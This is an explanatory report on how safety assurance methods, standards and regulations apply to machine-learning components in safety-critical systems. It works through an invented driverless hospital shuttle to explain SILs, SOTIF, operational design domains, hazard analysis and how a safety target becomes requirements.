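# Safety assurance for AI in safety-critical systems: formal methods, redundancy, fail-safes and incident investigation

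## What safety assurance is, and what learned components change

Safety assurance is the work of justifying confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways, airlines, car makers, chemical plants and nuclear operators all do it because their failures can kill people. Engineers developed the methods for machinery, electronics and software that people specify in writing, and in commercial aviation they have helped make fatal accidents rare. The US National Academies' consensus study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality risk of commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

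A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. It is usually a neural network, a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. A typical use is finding people in camera images. Driverless vehicles depend on such networks, and engineers are adding them to robots, medical devices and power grids.

This example, including its figures, is invented to illustrate the terms. A driverless shuttle carries staff around a hospital site at 20 km/h, and a person is in its path twice per operating hour. A learned, camera-based detector misses 1 person in 1,000. A separate stop function, which uses lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), misses 1 in 2,000. The operator wants at most one collision per million operating hours.

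### Hazards, demands and two kinds of fault

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. If the shuttle moves towards a person without braking, that is a hazard but not yet an accident, because the person may step aside. The word has roughly the same meaning in IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* describes a hazard as a situation in which most of the causes of an accident are already present and one or two more would make it happen.

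Risk combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is. No system has zero risk, so engineers call a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in that setting. For example, people accept more risk in a military aircraft than in an airliner of the same type. A demand is an occasion when a protective function must act. The shuttle's braking function has two demands an hour, while the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant may go years without one.

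Protective functions fail because of either random hardware faults or systematic faults. Random hardware faults come from wear, as when a relay sticks or a lidar motor burns out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but records from thousands of similar parts give a failure rate, and a second unit helps because two are unlikely to wear out together. Systematic faults are mistakes in a system's specification, design or upkeep. Every copy contains the mistake and fails when the triggering condition arises. Ron Bell, a former chair of the IEC's working group on functional safety, pointed out that duplication does not help in this case, because an error in a software specification brings down both channels at once.

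*Out of control* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), provides some evidence of how much systematic faults matter. It analyses 34 control-system incidents in process plants and machinery. According to the breakdown in IEC (2022), the primary cause was specification in 44 per cent of cases, design and implementation in 15 per cent, installation and commissioning in 6 per cent, changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, and operation and maintenance in 15 per cent. In 65 per cent of cases, therefore, the primary cause was present before the equipment entered service. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE still regards the lessons as valid.

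### Safety integrity levels

The central idea of IEC 61508 is that a safety function must either work or fail in a predictable, safe way. A train's air brake is an old example, since the brakes go on if the brake pipe loses pressure.

How reliable a safety function must be depends on the risk without it. In an IEC example, an installation would have a fatal event about once in 10 years without a safety function, and about once in 800 years with one that cuts the risk by a factor of 80. Engineers express the requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades that set how reliable a safety function must be and how rigorously its makers must develop it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives the numerical bands below; the hours in the third column are the inverse of the values in the second.

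| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demand | Operating hours per dangerous failure | Chance of failure at each demand, for rare demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million to 1 billion | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 1 million | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |

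The last column applies only to functions that act no more than once a year, the dividing line in HSE's *Control systems*. The shuttle's lidar function misses 1 person in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, which would be SIL 3 in that column, but it faces two demands an hour. With that many demands, the function on its own would miss one person every 1,000 hours, 100 times the maximum rate for SIL 1.

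The bands apply only to random hardware failures. Lundteigen and Rausand give this as the reason for having SILs at all, because a reliability target alone would leave out programming errors and mistakes in the specification. Nobody can calculate in advance how often an unknown design mistake will cause a failure, so each SIL also sets rules for how people specify, write, test and modify the software, with stricter rules at higher levels. Learned components disrupt this use of rigorous development in place of a calculated failure rate.

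### Functional safety and SOTIF

Functional safety is freedom from unacceptable risk caused by malfunctioning equipment. For example, the shuttle's camera might fail, so the designer can include a self-test that detects the blank image and stops the vehicle.

Suppose the camera, cable and computer all work and every self-test passes, but the network misses a person in a wheelchair because its training images included very few wheelchairs. This case falls under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which means freedom from unreasonable risk caused by a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers such cases and misuse that the designers could have foreseen.

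The missed wheelchair resembles a systematic fault in that every shuttle with the same network shares it, but engineers have to search for it differently. In functional safety work, an engineer goes through the parts and considers how each can fail. For SOTIF, the engineer has to go through situations, looking for those the system handles wrongly even when nothing in it is broken, and the list of situations is open-ended.

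### The conventional route for software

Ordinary software has an established process for safety assurance. The draft of the new software part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), lists the steps in order: a specification of safety requirements, architecture, detailed design, code, module tests, tests of the modules together, integration with the hardware, and validation of the whole system. Engineers often draw this process as a V, with design going down the left side and tests going up the right, each test level opposite the design level it checks.

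Traceability links the stages of the V. For example, a written requirement for the shuttle's speed limiter might be to cut drive power if the measured speed stays above 20 km/h for half a second. A few lines of code do this, and a few tests check them just under the limit, just over it, and with the speed sensor unplugged. An assessor can trace any line of code to the requirement that justifies it, or trace the requirement to its tests. If a test fails, a programmer finds the faulty line, corrects it, and repeats the tests that the change could affect. The third edition of the standard, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, keeps this approach. IEC has gathered the traceability requirements into one table for the whole software life cycle and added requirements for repeat testing after changes.

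### Where a learned component breaks the route

The first stage fails because nobody can write the complete specification. A developer can write "detect every person in the shuttle's path", but cannot state for every possible image whether it shows such a person. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that if someone could state the right output for every input, ordinary code could probably do the job. Developers collect examples instead, and the examples become the real specification. That specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan.

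Written specifications can be incomplete too, as the 44 per cent in the HSE study shows, but a reviewer can read one and notice a missing clause. A shortage of wheelchairs among a million images is much harder to notice, and a reviewer could not detect it from the written requirement, which covers "every person".

Training data, rather than design decisions, determine how a learned component behaves. To train a neural network on images that people have labelled, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the labels and adjusts the numbers inside the network to reduce the total error. The total can be low even when the network does poorly on rare cases, because common cases dominate the sum. The network can also get the right answers for the wrong reasons. The National Academies committee cites a classifier for bears and dogs that relied on snow in the background. Even a network that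 makes no errors on its training images is not guaranteed to perform well on new ones. Statistical bounds on its error exist, but they rely on assumptions that do not hold in practice.

The next step is to trace the failure to its cause, but engineers cannot trace it to a line of code. The program that runs the network is conventional, and engineers can prove that it will not crash. The reason the network missed the wheelchair is spread over its millions of numbers, where no reviewer can find it. Repair is just as difficult. The developer can add wheelchair images and retrain, but retraining alters the network's behaviour on all inputs, including those it handled correctly, so the developer has to repeat all the testing. Adelard consider it effectively impossible to eliminate every error this way.

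Learned components also make it harder to separate random faults from systematic ones. A trained network that no longer changes will generally miss the same image every time, as will a second copy of it, so its failures are systematic in principle. Because nobody can describe the set of images that cause them, Adelard find it more practical to treat them as random. In the shuttle's figure of 1 miss in 1,000, the randomness comes from who walks in front of the vehicle, not from wear in the network.

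Networks are also hard to test because their output can change sharply when the input barely changes. Tests of the speed limiter at 19.9 and 20.1 km/h are good evidence of how it behaves at 15 and 25, but a network may handle two images correctly and fail on a third that is almost identical. In a well-known demonstration, researchers altered a photograph of a school bus too slightly for the eye to notice, and AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled it an ostrich. They constructed the alteration deliberately, so the result is little evidence of how often such failures arise naturally. But it shows that passing a test on one input is weak evidence about similar inputs. Defences against such attacks are incomplete. The National Academies committee put the best accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to them, at not much above 70 per cent.

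Finally, conditions change after training. Medical imaging systems often do worse when they move from the university hospital that supplied the training data to one with a different mix of patients. The shuttle's site might acquire a new type of motorised stretcher. Engineers can add a novelty detector to flag unfamiliar objects, but a network learns only the features that its training task required, so the detector can miss an object that is new in some other respect. Testing before deployment cannot establish whether the training data varied in all the ways that matter. Letting the network keep learning in service would make assurance harder, because someone would have to show that every possible change was safe. Adelard judge this infeasible in most cases and assume that the network stays fixed after training.

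### The gap between machine learning and safety engineering

The National Academies committee, which considered practice up to the end of 2024, attributed the main difficulty to the different methods, standards and cultures of machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, who have little contact with each other. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025), committee member Thomas Dietterich said that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. The chair, George Pappas, added that safety engineers restrict where a system may operate until they can show that it performs, while machine-learning researchers want one model that works everywhere. In the committee's view, developers have consequently put systems on public roads and elsewhere without first ensuring the properties that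 keep people safe.

Its main comparison is between 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and an error rate of 10⁻⁹, a common expectation for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the 97 per cent, which comes from a 2019 paper, is measured per picture, while the SIL bands for frequent demand are measured in failures per hour. A vehicle also takes many pictures of a person as it approaches, so one wrong label need not mean a collision. But the gap remains after allowing for these differences. The shuttle's detector misses only 1 person in 1,000, yet it would still miss someone every 500 operating hours.

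The National Academies committee concluded that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap by themselves. It wants better components, particularly ones that reliably measure their own uncertainty and maintain a verified accuracy across all the conditions they are meant for. Until those exist, the system around the component has to compensate, for example by using other sensors or slowing the vehicle when recognition is doubtful. The committee also called for new standards and a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields.

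A team putting a shuttle into service first identifies the laws and standards that apply, then defines the conditions in which the vehicle may run, lists the hazards and sets numerical targets. Next, it designs the system with redundant channels, monitors that can overrule the learned component, and a safe state to fall back on. Makers of robots and process plants face the same design problem. The team then gathers evidence from the training data, mathematical proof, tests and road miles, and uses it to build a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Once the shuttle is running, the operator has to keep the safety case valid as the site and software change, and to report and investigate what goes wrong. The National Academies committee proposes that an independent body analyse the causes of incidents, including near misses, and that developers be required to upgrade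 systems already in service to remove those causes.

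## Finding the rules and standards that apply

The developer of the hospital shuttle needs to know which authority will assess the vehicle, what evidence it expects, and whether the assessment will happen before the vehicle enters service or only after something goes wrong. The answers depend mostly on the country and the product's legal category, and much less on the technology. On roads open to public traffic, the shuttle is a motor vehicle. On a fenced site, the same shuttle may instead count as a machine or as work equipment, which brings in different laws and inspectors.

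### Approval, self-certification and site licences

Aviation, European railways and countries that use UN type approval for road vehicles all require prior approval. An authority examines the evidence for a design, and any argument about that evidence takes place before the public rides in the vehicle. Once the authority approves the design, the manufacturer may sell any number of matching copies. This process is awkward for learned components because an authority with no agreed method of judging them has to negotiate case by case. Retraining a network also changes the approved design, so the shuttle's manufacturer might have to go back to the authority after each update.

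In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, by testing vehicles, investigating defects and ordering recalls. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags, but none specifies how well software must drive, so oversight of driverless cars depends heavily on enforcement. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo, the leading US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. States can also require permits in advance, as California does for driverless cars.

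Enforcement after sale works best against failures that happen often. If the shuttle hit people ten times as often as its target allows, it would still hit someone only about once in 100,000 operating hours. A fleet of 100 shuttles would run for an average of 1,000 hours each before investigators had a collision to examine.

Nuclear regulators license an operator to run a particular site, so the supplier of a learned component cannot get one approval that covers every site. Each operator has to justify the component in its own plant and keep the justification current as the plant changes.

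### Road vehicles: the UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADS). An ADS is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task within the conditions it is meant for. The Forum voted on the same requirements twice because it works under two treaties with different members. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour. Under that agreement, a vehicle from one member country can go on sale in the others without further checks. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

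The 1958 version, UN Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it can be adopted and take effect on the same day, at the end of January 2027. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News) gives a start date about a month after the vote, which does not fit this procedure. The regulation will not bind a country that objects or gives notice that it will not apply it. Regulation 185 covers categories of passenger vehicles, goods vehicles and light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so the shuttle would probably be covered whatever its size. Meanwhile, the European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

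The 1998 version is a global technical regulation, and it puts no direct duty on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that, after a vote in favour, each country either starts a national process to adopt some or all of the text or tells the Forum in writing why it cannot. Vorano's *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Canada has to develop domestic rules within the next few years. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's delegate described a national regulation that builds on the draft but has additional and more detailed provisions. A manufacturer that satisfies the UN text may therefore still have to meet several national versions of it.

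Under both instruments, the manufacturer has to show that the ADS can perform the whole driving task and that it interacts safely with its users. The other required parts are:

- a safety management system, meaning standing arrangements for controlling safety risks, which auditors check;
- credible testing by simulation, on a track and on real roads;
- a safety case for the ADS;
- monitoring and reporting once vehicles are in use;
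- equipment in the vehicle that records safety-relevant data.

The Forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they still make sense for vehicles with no driver's controls.

The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), its briefing on the January draft, that the rules contain no single performance figure that a vehicle must reach. The UN's general expectation is that an ADS drives at least as well as a competent human. The shuttle's target of one collision per million operating hours is therefore the operator's own choice, and someone has to defend it. They could start with how often careful drivers hit people on hospital sites at 20 km/h, if such records exist.

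### Road vehicles: the United States

The United States voted for the global technical regulation but has not turned it into national law. The safety case is a poor fit with self-certification. US law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can test its own product against them, but two competent assessors can disagree about a safety case. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Claims Journal, that he wants manufacturers to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements".

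His agency's planned rule on ADS performance would therefore list "behavioral competencies", things a driverless car must be able to do, and set a repeatable test for each. The rule is at the earliest stage. NHTSA scheduled a request for comments for October 2026 and aims to finish the rule before the current presidential term ends in January 2029. The tests would give manufacturers certainty, but only about the situations they cover. A safety case can address untested situations, but it relies on judgement. A regulator could require both, as the UN rules do.

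NHTSA has moved faster in removing rules that assume a human driver. In June 2026 it proposed to drop the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that people never drive, while keeping the braking performance requirements, and Morrison wants to do the same for mirrors. In October it published a proposal on equipment, including cyan lights, for vehicles that only an ADS drives. *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes* (Carter, 2026) describes these changes as convenient for Tesla. The June and October proposals and the mirror change determine which vehicles a company may build, but don't add to what it must show about the software's driving.

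### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs in advance, but it has no finished rules for learned components. It sorts uses of AI by how much the human still does, on a scale that EASA (2026) describes as follows:

| Level | What the AI does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information | Has no direct interaction with it, and it has no link to decisions |
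| 1 | Assists with information or decisions | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically | Works with it and oversees it |
| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Intervenes little or not at all in real time |

On this scale the driverless shuttle would be at Level 3. The agency's first proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 of November 2025, cover only systems below that level, which assist people or cooperate with them. They set general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not yet published its replies, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general specifications to individual parts of aviation.

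Level 3 appears in Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper, which the agency published in June 2026. The proposed issue also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and to symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. The paper is non-binding guidance, but it is the best indication of what EASA will want to see. In its announcement, EASA (2026) mentioned operations where the human user is remote or absent, and invited comments until 12 August.

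For now, an applicant does best to talk to the agency early. EASA lists questions to discuss: what the system is for and what it must not be used for, how the developer selected and labelled the data, whether the tests cover abnormal conditions, and who is responsible for a decision when automation is advanced. The effort should match the risk. A tool needs formal qualification if engineers rely on its output unchecked, but may not if people check that output fully and independently.

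The industry is also writing its own method. EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, and its American counterpart SAE are preparing a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for aircraft systems that use machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence*, the EUROCAE working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and use cases should follow in June 2027, along with a study of where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning. Even if the standard comes out on time, its first users will not have this material for six months. The standard will be voluntary, but aviation authorities can accept it as a way of showing compliance, which is how DO-178C, the standard for conventional airborne software, became influential.

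### Railways

European rail authorities also approve vehicles and signalling before they enter service. An independent body has to assess how the company managed the risk of any significant change. The evidence usually follows the EN 50126 family of standards. EN 50126 sets out a life cycle for reliability and safety from concept to disposal, EN 50129 covers the safety case for signalling electronics, and EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, covers software.

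The standards in this family use safety integrity levels (SILs) and require written requirements and traceability, which learned components lack. EN 50128 recommended against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 1 to 4, but that narrow entry has little bearing on a camera network that detects people on the track. Suppliers still have no settled way to claim a SIL for such a network. The cautious course is to claim none and to assign the safety function to conventional equipment that can stop the train without relying on the network.

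### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, affects transport mostly indirectly. Its requirements for high-risk AI include risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. How they apply to a product depends on which section of the Act's Annex I lists the law for that product.

Section A includes toys, lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. The requirements will apply directly to high-risk AI in these products from 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set that date in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed separately in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply.

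Section B of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* includes motor vehicles, rail interoperability, marine equipment, unmanned aircraft and, since the July amendment, machinery. Only a few articles of the Act apply to these products. The substantive requirements are meant to come through each sector's own legislation, and EASA wrote its 2025 proposal in response to the Act's requirements. The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore watch for changes to EU vehicle approval law rather than treat August 2028 as its deadline.

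If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a Section A product before the deadline, it can go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. For a product with a learned component, someone will have to decide whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

### Which are binding, and what the voluntary standards add

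| Rule or standard | Position in early December 2026 | Force |
|---|---|---|
| UN global technical regulation on ADS | Adopted 24 June 2026 | Manufacturers have duties only under national rules that adopt it |
| UN Regulation 185 | Objection period runs to late January 2027 | Binding once in force, in countries that apply it |
| US rule on ADS performance | Early planning | None yet |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | None yet |
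| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Voluntary |
| EN 50126 family | In use | Voluntary in itself, though rules and contracts often call for it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk requirements | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Binding, but indirect for most transport |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (AI in road vehicles) | Published 2024 | Voluntary |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (AI and functional safety) | Published 2024 | Voluntary, information only |
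| UL 4600 (autonomous products) | Third edition, 2023 | Voluntary |

A voluntary standard can still be hard to avoid, because customers write it into contracts and courts may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the European Union, a product that follows an officially referenced "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

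ISO/PAS 8800 is the closest fit for the shuttle's detector. It covers errors caused by the learned component's own shortcomings, and leaves random hardware faults and conventional software errors to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the example of a camera network that recognises stop signs. The safety analysis first sets how many signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Engineers convert that into a permitted chance of missing any one sign, then allow for the number of video frames in which the sign appears and the distance the car needs to brake. The resulting requirement is that the network detect a stop sign in the right place in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres. Another requirement limits false detections, since a car that brakes for no reason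 may be hit from behind.

This partly replaces the complete specification that nobody can write, but the wording needs care. If the 95 per cent is an average over all frames, a network could still pass even if it never recognises one sign in twenty, perhaps because leaves cover part of it. Hawkins notes that developers must also report known weaknesses, and what triggers them, to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who can then compensate for them.

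ISO/IEC TR 5469 is broader and sets no requirements. It describes how AI can relate to a safety function in any industry and what properties to consider. Its successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is intended to set requirements. UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product and gives long lists of hazards and common mistakes for the case to address. It sets no minimum score for driving performance, so a company that follows it has to choose and justify its own safety target.

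## Setting operating limits, hazards and safety targets

Before the shuttle's team can set safety requirements, it has to decide where and when the vehicle will run and work out what could go wrong there. *Besondere Anforderungen des automatisierten Fahrens an den Entwurf* (2025), a German text on designing automated vehicles, explains that this comes early because the hazards follow mainly from what the vehicle is meant to do and the limits of its surroundings, and because the protection against them shapes the whole design.

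### Writing the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. Under the UN rules, as Sidley describes them, a manufacturer must specify the geographic limits, the types of road and their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other traffic. ISO 34503 provides a hierarchy of such conditions and a format for writing them down, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*. The invented shuttle's ODD might cover the mapped service roads of the hospital site, at up to 20 km/h, by day or under working street lights, in rain but not snow, with visibility of at least 30 metres.

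The shuttle must detect whether each condition holds. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for driverless vehicles, requires a vehicle to recognise the boundaries of its ODD and anticipate leaving it. The conditions it has to recognise include rain, snow, fog, light level, time of day and road markings. The shuttle can check for "visibility of at least 30 metres" by testing whether its lidar still finds signposts at known distances, but "good weather" is too vague to check. To anticipate leaving its ODD, it also needs a margin. For example, it could head for a stopping place once visibility falls below 40 metres.

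A vehicle cannot sense some conditions in time, such as a fire drill that is about to send hundreds of people onto the road. For these conditions, the NDS Association, an industry body for digital map standards, describes a server that marks each road as allowed or prohibited, using infrastructure data, reports from other vehicles and, where necessary, human supervision. Automated driving is always blocked on a prohibited road, and the vehicle must still check conditions on an allowed road with its own sensors. The hospital's control room could close the road to automated driving before the drill, but this works only if someone remembers to do it and the message reaches the shuttle.

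Position errors near the edge of an ODD can make it unclear whether a vehicle is inside. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which covers automated valet parking, lets a vehicle continue if a brief location error made it falsely appear to leave its ODD and it then confirms that it is inside. The regulation also requires a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD. The shuttle's operator would need a similar process, for example when the hospital builds a new ambulance bay, even though the shuttle is not a parking system.

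### Finding hazards in malfunctions

The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers identify how each function could go wrong and rate the result on three scales. Severity runs from no injury (S0) to life-threatening or fatal injury (S3). Exposure is how often the vehicle is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (E0 to E4). Controllability is how likely the driver or someone else is to prevent the harm, and C3 is the worst rating.

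The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D. Only the worst rating on all three scales leads to ASIL D. Each step down on a scale generally lowers the level by one, until ordinary quality management is enough.

The shuttle is heavy enough to kill a frail patient at 20 km/h, so a brake failure with a person ahead has severity S3. Someone is in the shuttle's path twice an hour, so exposure is E4. There is no driver to pull a handbrake, and a patient on crutches cannot jump aside, so controllability is C3. Loss of braking is therefore rated ASIL D.

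Like a SIL, the ASIL sets both a limit on random hardware faults and how rigorous development must be. It also affects the choice of safety analysis, as *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes. Engineers can work from known causes to their possible effects, or from a known effect back to its causes, and the standard recommends or requires a combination of the two, depending on the ASIL.

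For ASIL D, the hardware target is fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is 1 per cent of the shuttle's allowance of one collision per million hours. Most of the allowance is left for other causes, above all a fully working system failing to detect people. The ISO 26262 analysis does not cover those causes.

### Finding hazards when nothing breaks

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, can find such cases. The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. It then draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. The shuttle's software commands the brakes, for instance, and a remote assistant may tell a stopped shuttle that the road is clear. For each command, the team looks for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

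| How a braking command can be unsafe | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | The detector misses a wheelchair user and the shuttle drives on |
| It causes harm when given | The shuttle brakes hard for a plastic bag and a standing passenger falls |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The shuttle waits for several detections and brakes too late |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The shuttle moves off when a child beside the bumper drops out of the camera's view |

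The team then works out how each unsafe command could arise. In the case of the child, the camera, software and brakes all work as built. The fault is in the design, which relies on the assumption that nobody is there if nobody is in view.

The team cannot make the shuttle brake as hard as possible in every uncertain situation, because a passenger could fall. For vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers, the European Commission limits acceleration, including braking, to 2.4 m/s². It accepts higher values in an emergency or where traffic rules specify a different limit.

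STPA has no ratings, so it does not show which of several dozen unsafe commands deserves the most work. It can also miss a hazard if the diagram leaves out a controller, such as the security guard who waves vehicles through a gate. A team therefore has good reason to use both STPA, to find more hazards, and the ISO 26262 ratings, to decide how rigorously to address malfunctions.

### Choosing an acceptance criterion

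Neither method determines how much risk is acceptable. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, lists several principles for deciding this. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that each principle needs a benchmark to compare the risk with.

Under British workplace law, risk must be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the principle to neural networks and other complex models, defines it as reducing risk until further reduction is disproportionate to the benefits. One advantage is that the duty becomes stricter as technology improves. If a much better lidar becomes cheap, the operator cannot justify keeping the old one just because it once met a target. But the best practicable system may still be too dangerous, so ALARP needs a fixed upper limit on risk alongside it. For example, a network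 that misreads one stop sign in 200 is unfit to drive a car even if nobody can build a better one.

The French rail principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB) requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the existing one. The team can use this as an acceptance criterion if there is a comparable system. It suits a new driverless metro line that replaces an old one, but the shuttle has no such predecessor. Because the comparison is overall, a reduction in one risk can also make up for an increase in another.

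A positive risk balance means that automated vehicles cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. This comparison can be made even where no similar machine exists, and it fits the argument that automation should save lives. However, an average can hide a higher risk to some groups. The shuttle could halve total collisions and still hit more wheelchair users than the previous minibus drivers did. Being safer than the average driver may not satisfy the public either. In a 2024 survey that Consumer Reports (2026) cited to US regulators, 68 per cent of US adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary cars.

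The European Commission's approval rules also use human driving as the benchmark, defining unreasonable risk as more risk than a manually driven vehicle poses in a comparable service. The Commission suggests a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per operating hour, based on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, but lets manufacturers justify other measures. The shuttle's target of 10⁻⁶ collisions per hour would meet that limit if no more than one collision in ten were fatal. That proportion is plausible for healthy adults at 20 km/h, but the operator would need evidence that it holds for hospital patients.

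The UN benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the average driver because it excludes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and it doesn't depend on any particular technology. However, it is difficult to measure, and Consumer Reports objected that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria that manufacturers can certify against and regulators can check. Proposed UN guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let manufacturers choose their own method and have them explain how they apply the concept. Regulators would not presume any one approach to be better than the others.

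One approach is to simulate a skilled and attentive reference driver to decide which collisions are preventable. UN Regulation 157, a 2021 rule for automated lane keeping, did this, but *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) explains that the method covered only three types of scenario. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) still treats the question of which collisions a competent driver can prevent as a research topic.

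The other approach is to judge behaviour. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (2024) proposes scoring vehicles against a list of competencies based on EU rules and Britain's Highway Code. Such a score could show that the shuttle gives way properly, but would not by itself give a collision rate.

For the shuttle, the most defensible choice is to combine the operator's fixed limit of one collision per million hours with ALARP. The operator would meet the limit and also make any further improvement that is reasonably practicable.

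### Turning the target into requirements

With two demands an hour, a million operating hours bring 2 million demands. If every missed demand led to a collision, the shuttle could miss at most 1 in 2 million. Some people would step aside in time, but the team should not count on that at a hospital. Because the lidar function shares the task, the detector itself is required to miss no more than 1 person in 1,000.

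Developers can't build or test to that requirement until it specifies which people it covers. The European Commission lists pedestrians, wheelchair users and people on bicycles and scooters among those a vehicle must detect. For valet parking, it also makes manufacturers specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object behind curves and at the tops and bottoms of ramps. For the shuttle, this object might be a toddler or a patient who has fallen on the road.

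The detection distance depends on braking. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels 5.6 metres per second and needs 6.4 metres to stop at 2.4 m/s². Adding 0.9 metres for the brakes to respond and 2 metres of clearance brings the total to 9.3 metres. If the detector has to work from 15 metres, the shuttle has 5.7 metres, or about one second, to detect a person. A camera running at ten frames a second captures about ten frames in that time, and a person counts as missed if the detector fails in all ten. If the software waits for several detections before braking, to avoid false alarms, the system can tolerate fewer failed frames.

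The requirement has to count people, because converting it into an error rate per frame would mean assuming that the errors are independent. On that assumption, a detector that missed people in half of all frames would miss only 1 person in 1,024 in all ten frames, and would pass. But the ten frames show the same person in the same clothes and light, so a network that fails on the first will probably fail on the second. The requirement also needs a separate limit for each important group. Otherwise, if wheelchair users were fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people in the shuttle's path, the detector could miss all of them and still pass.

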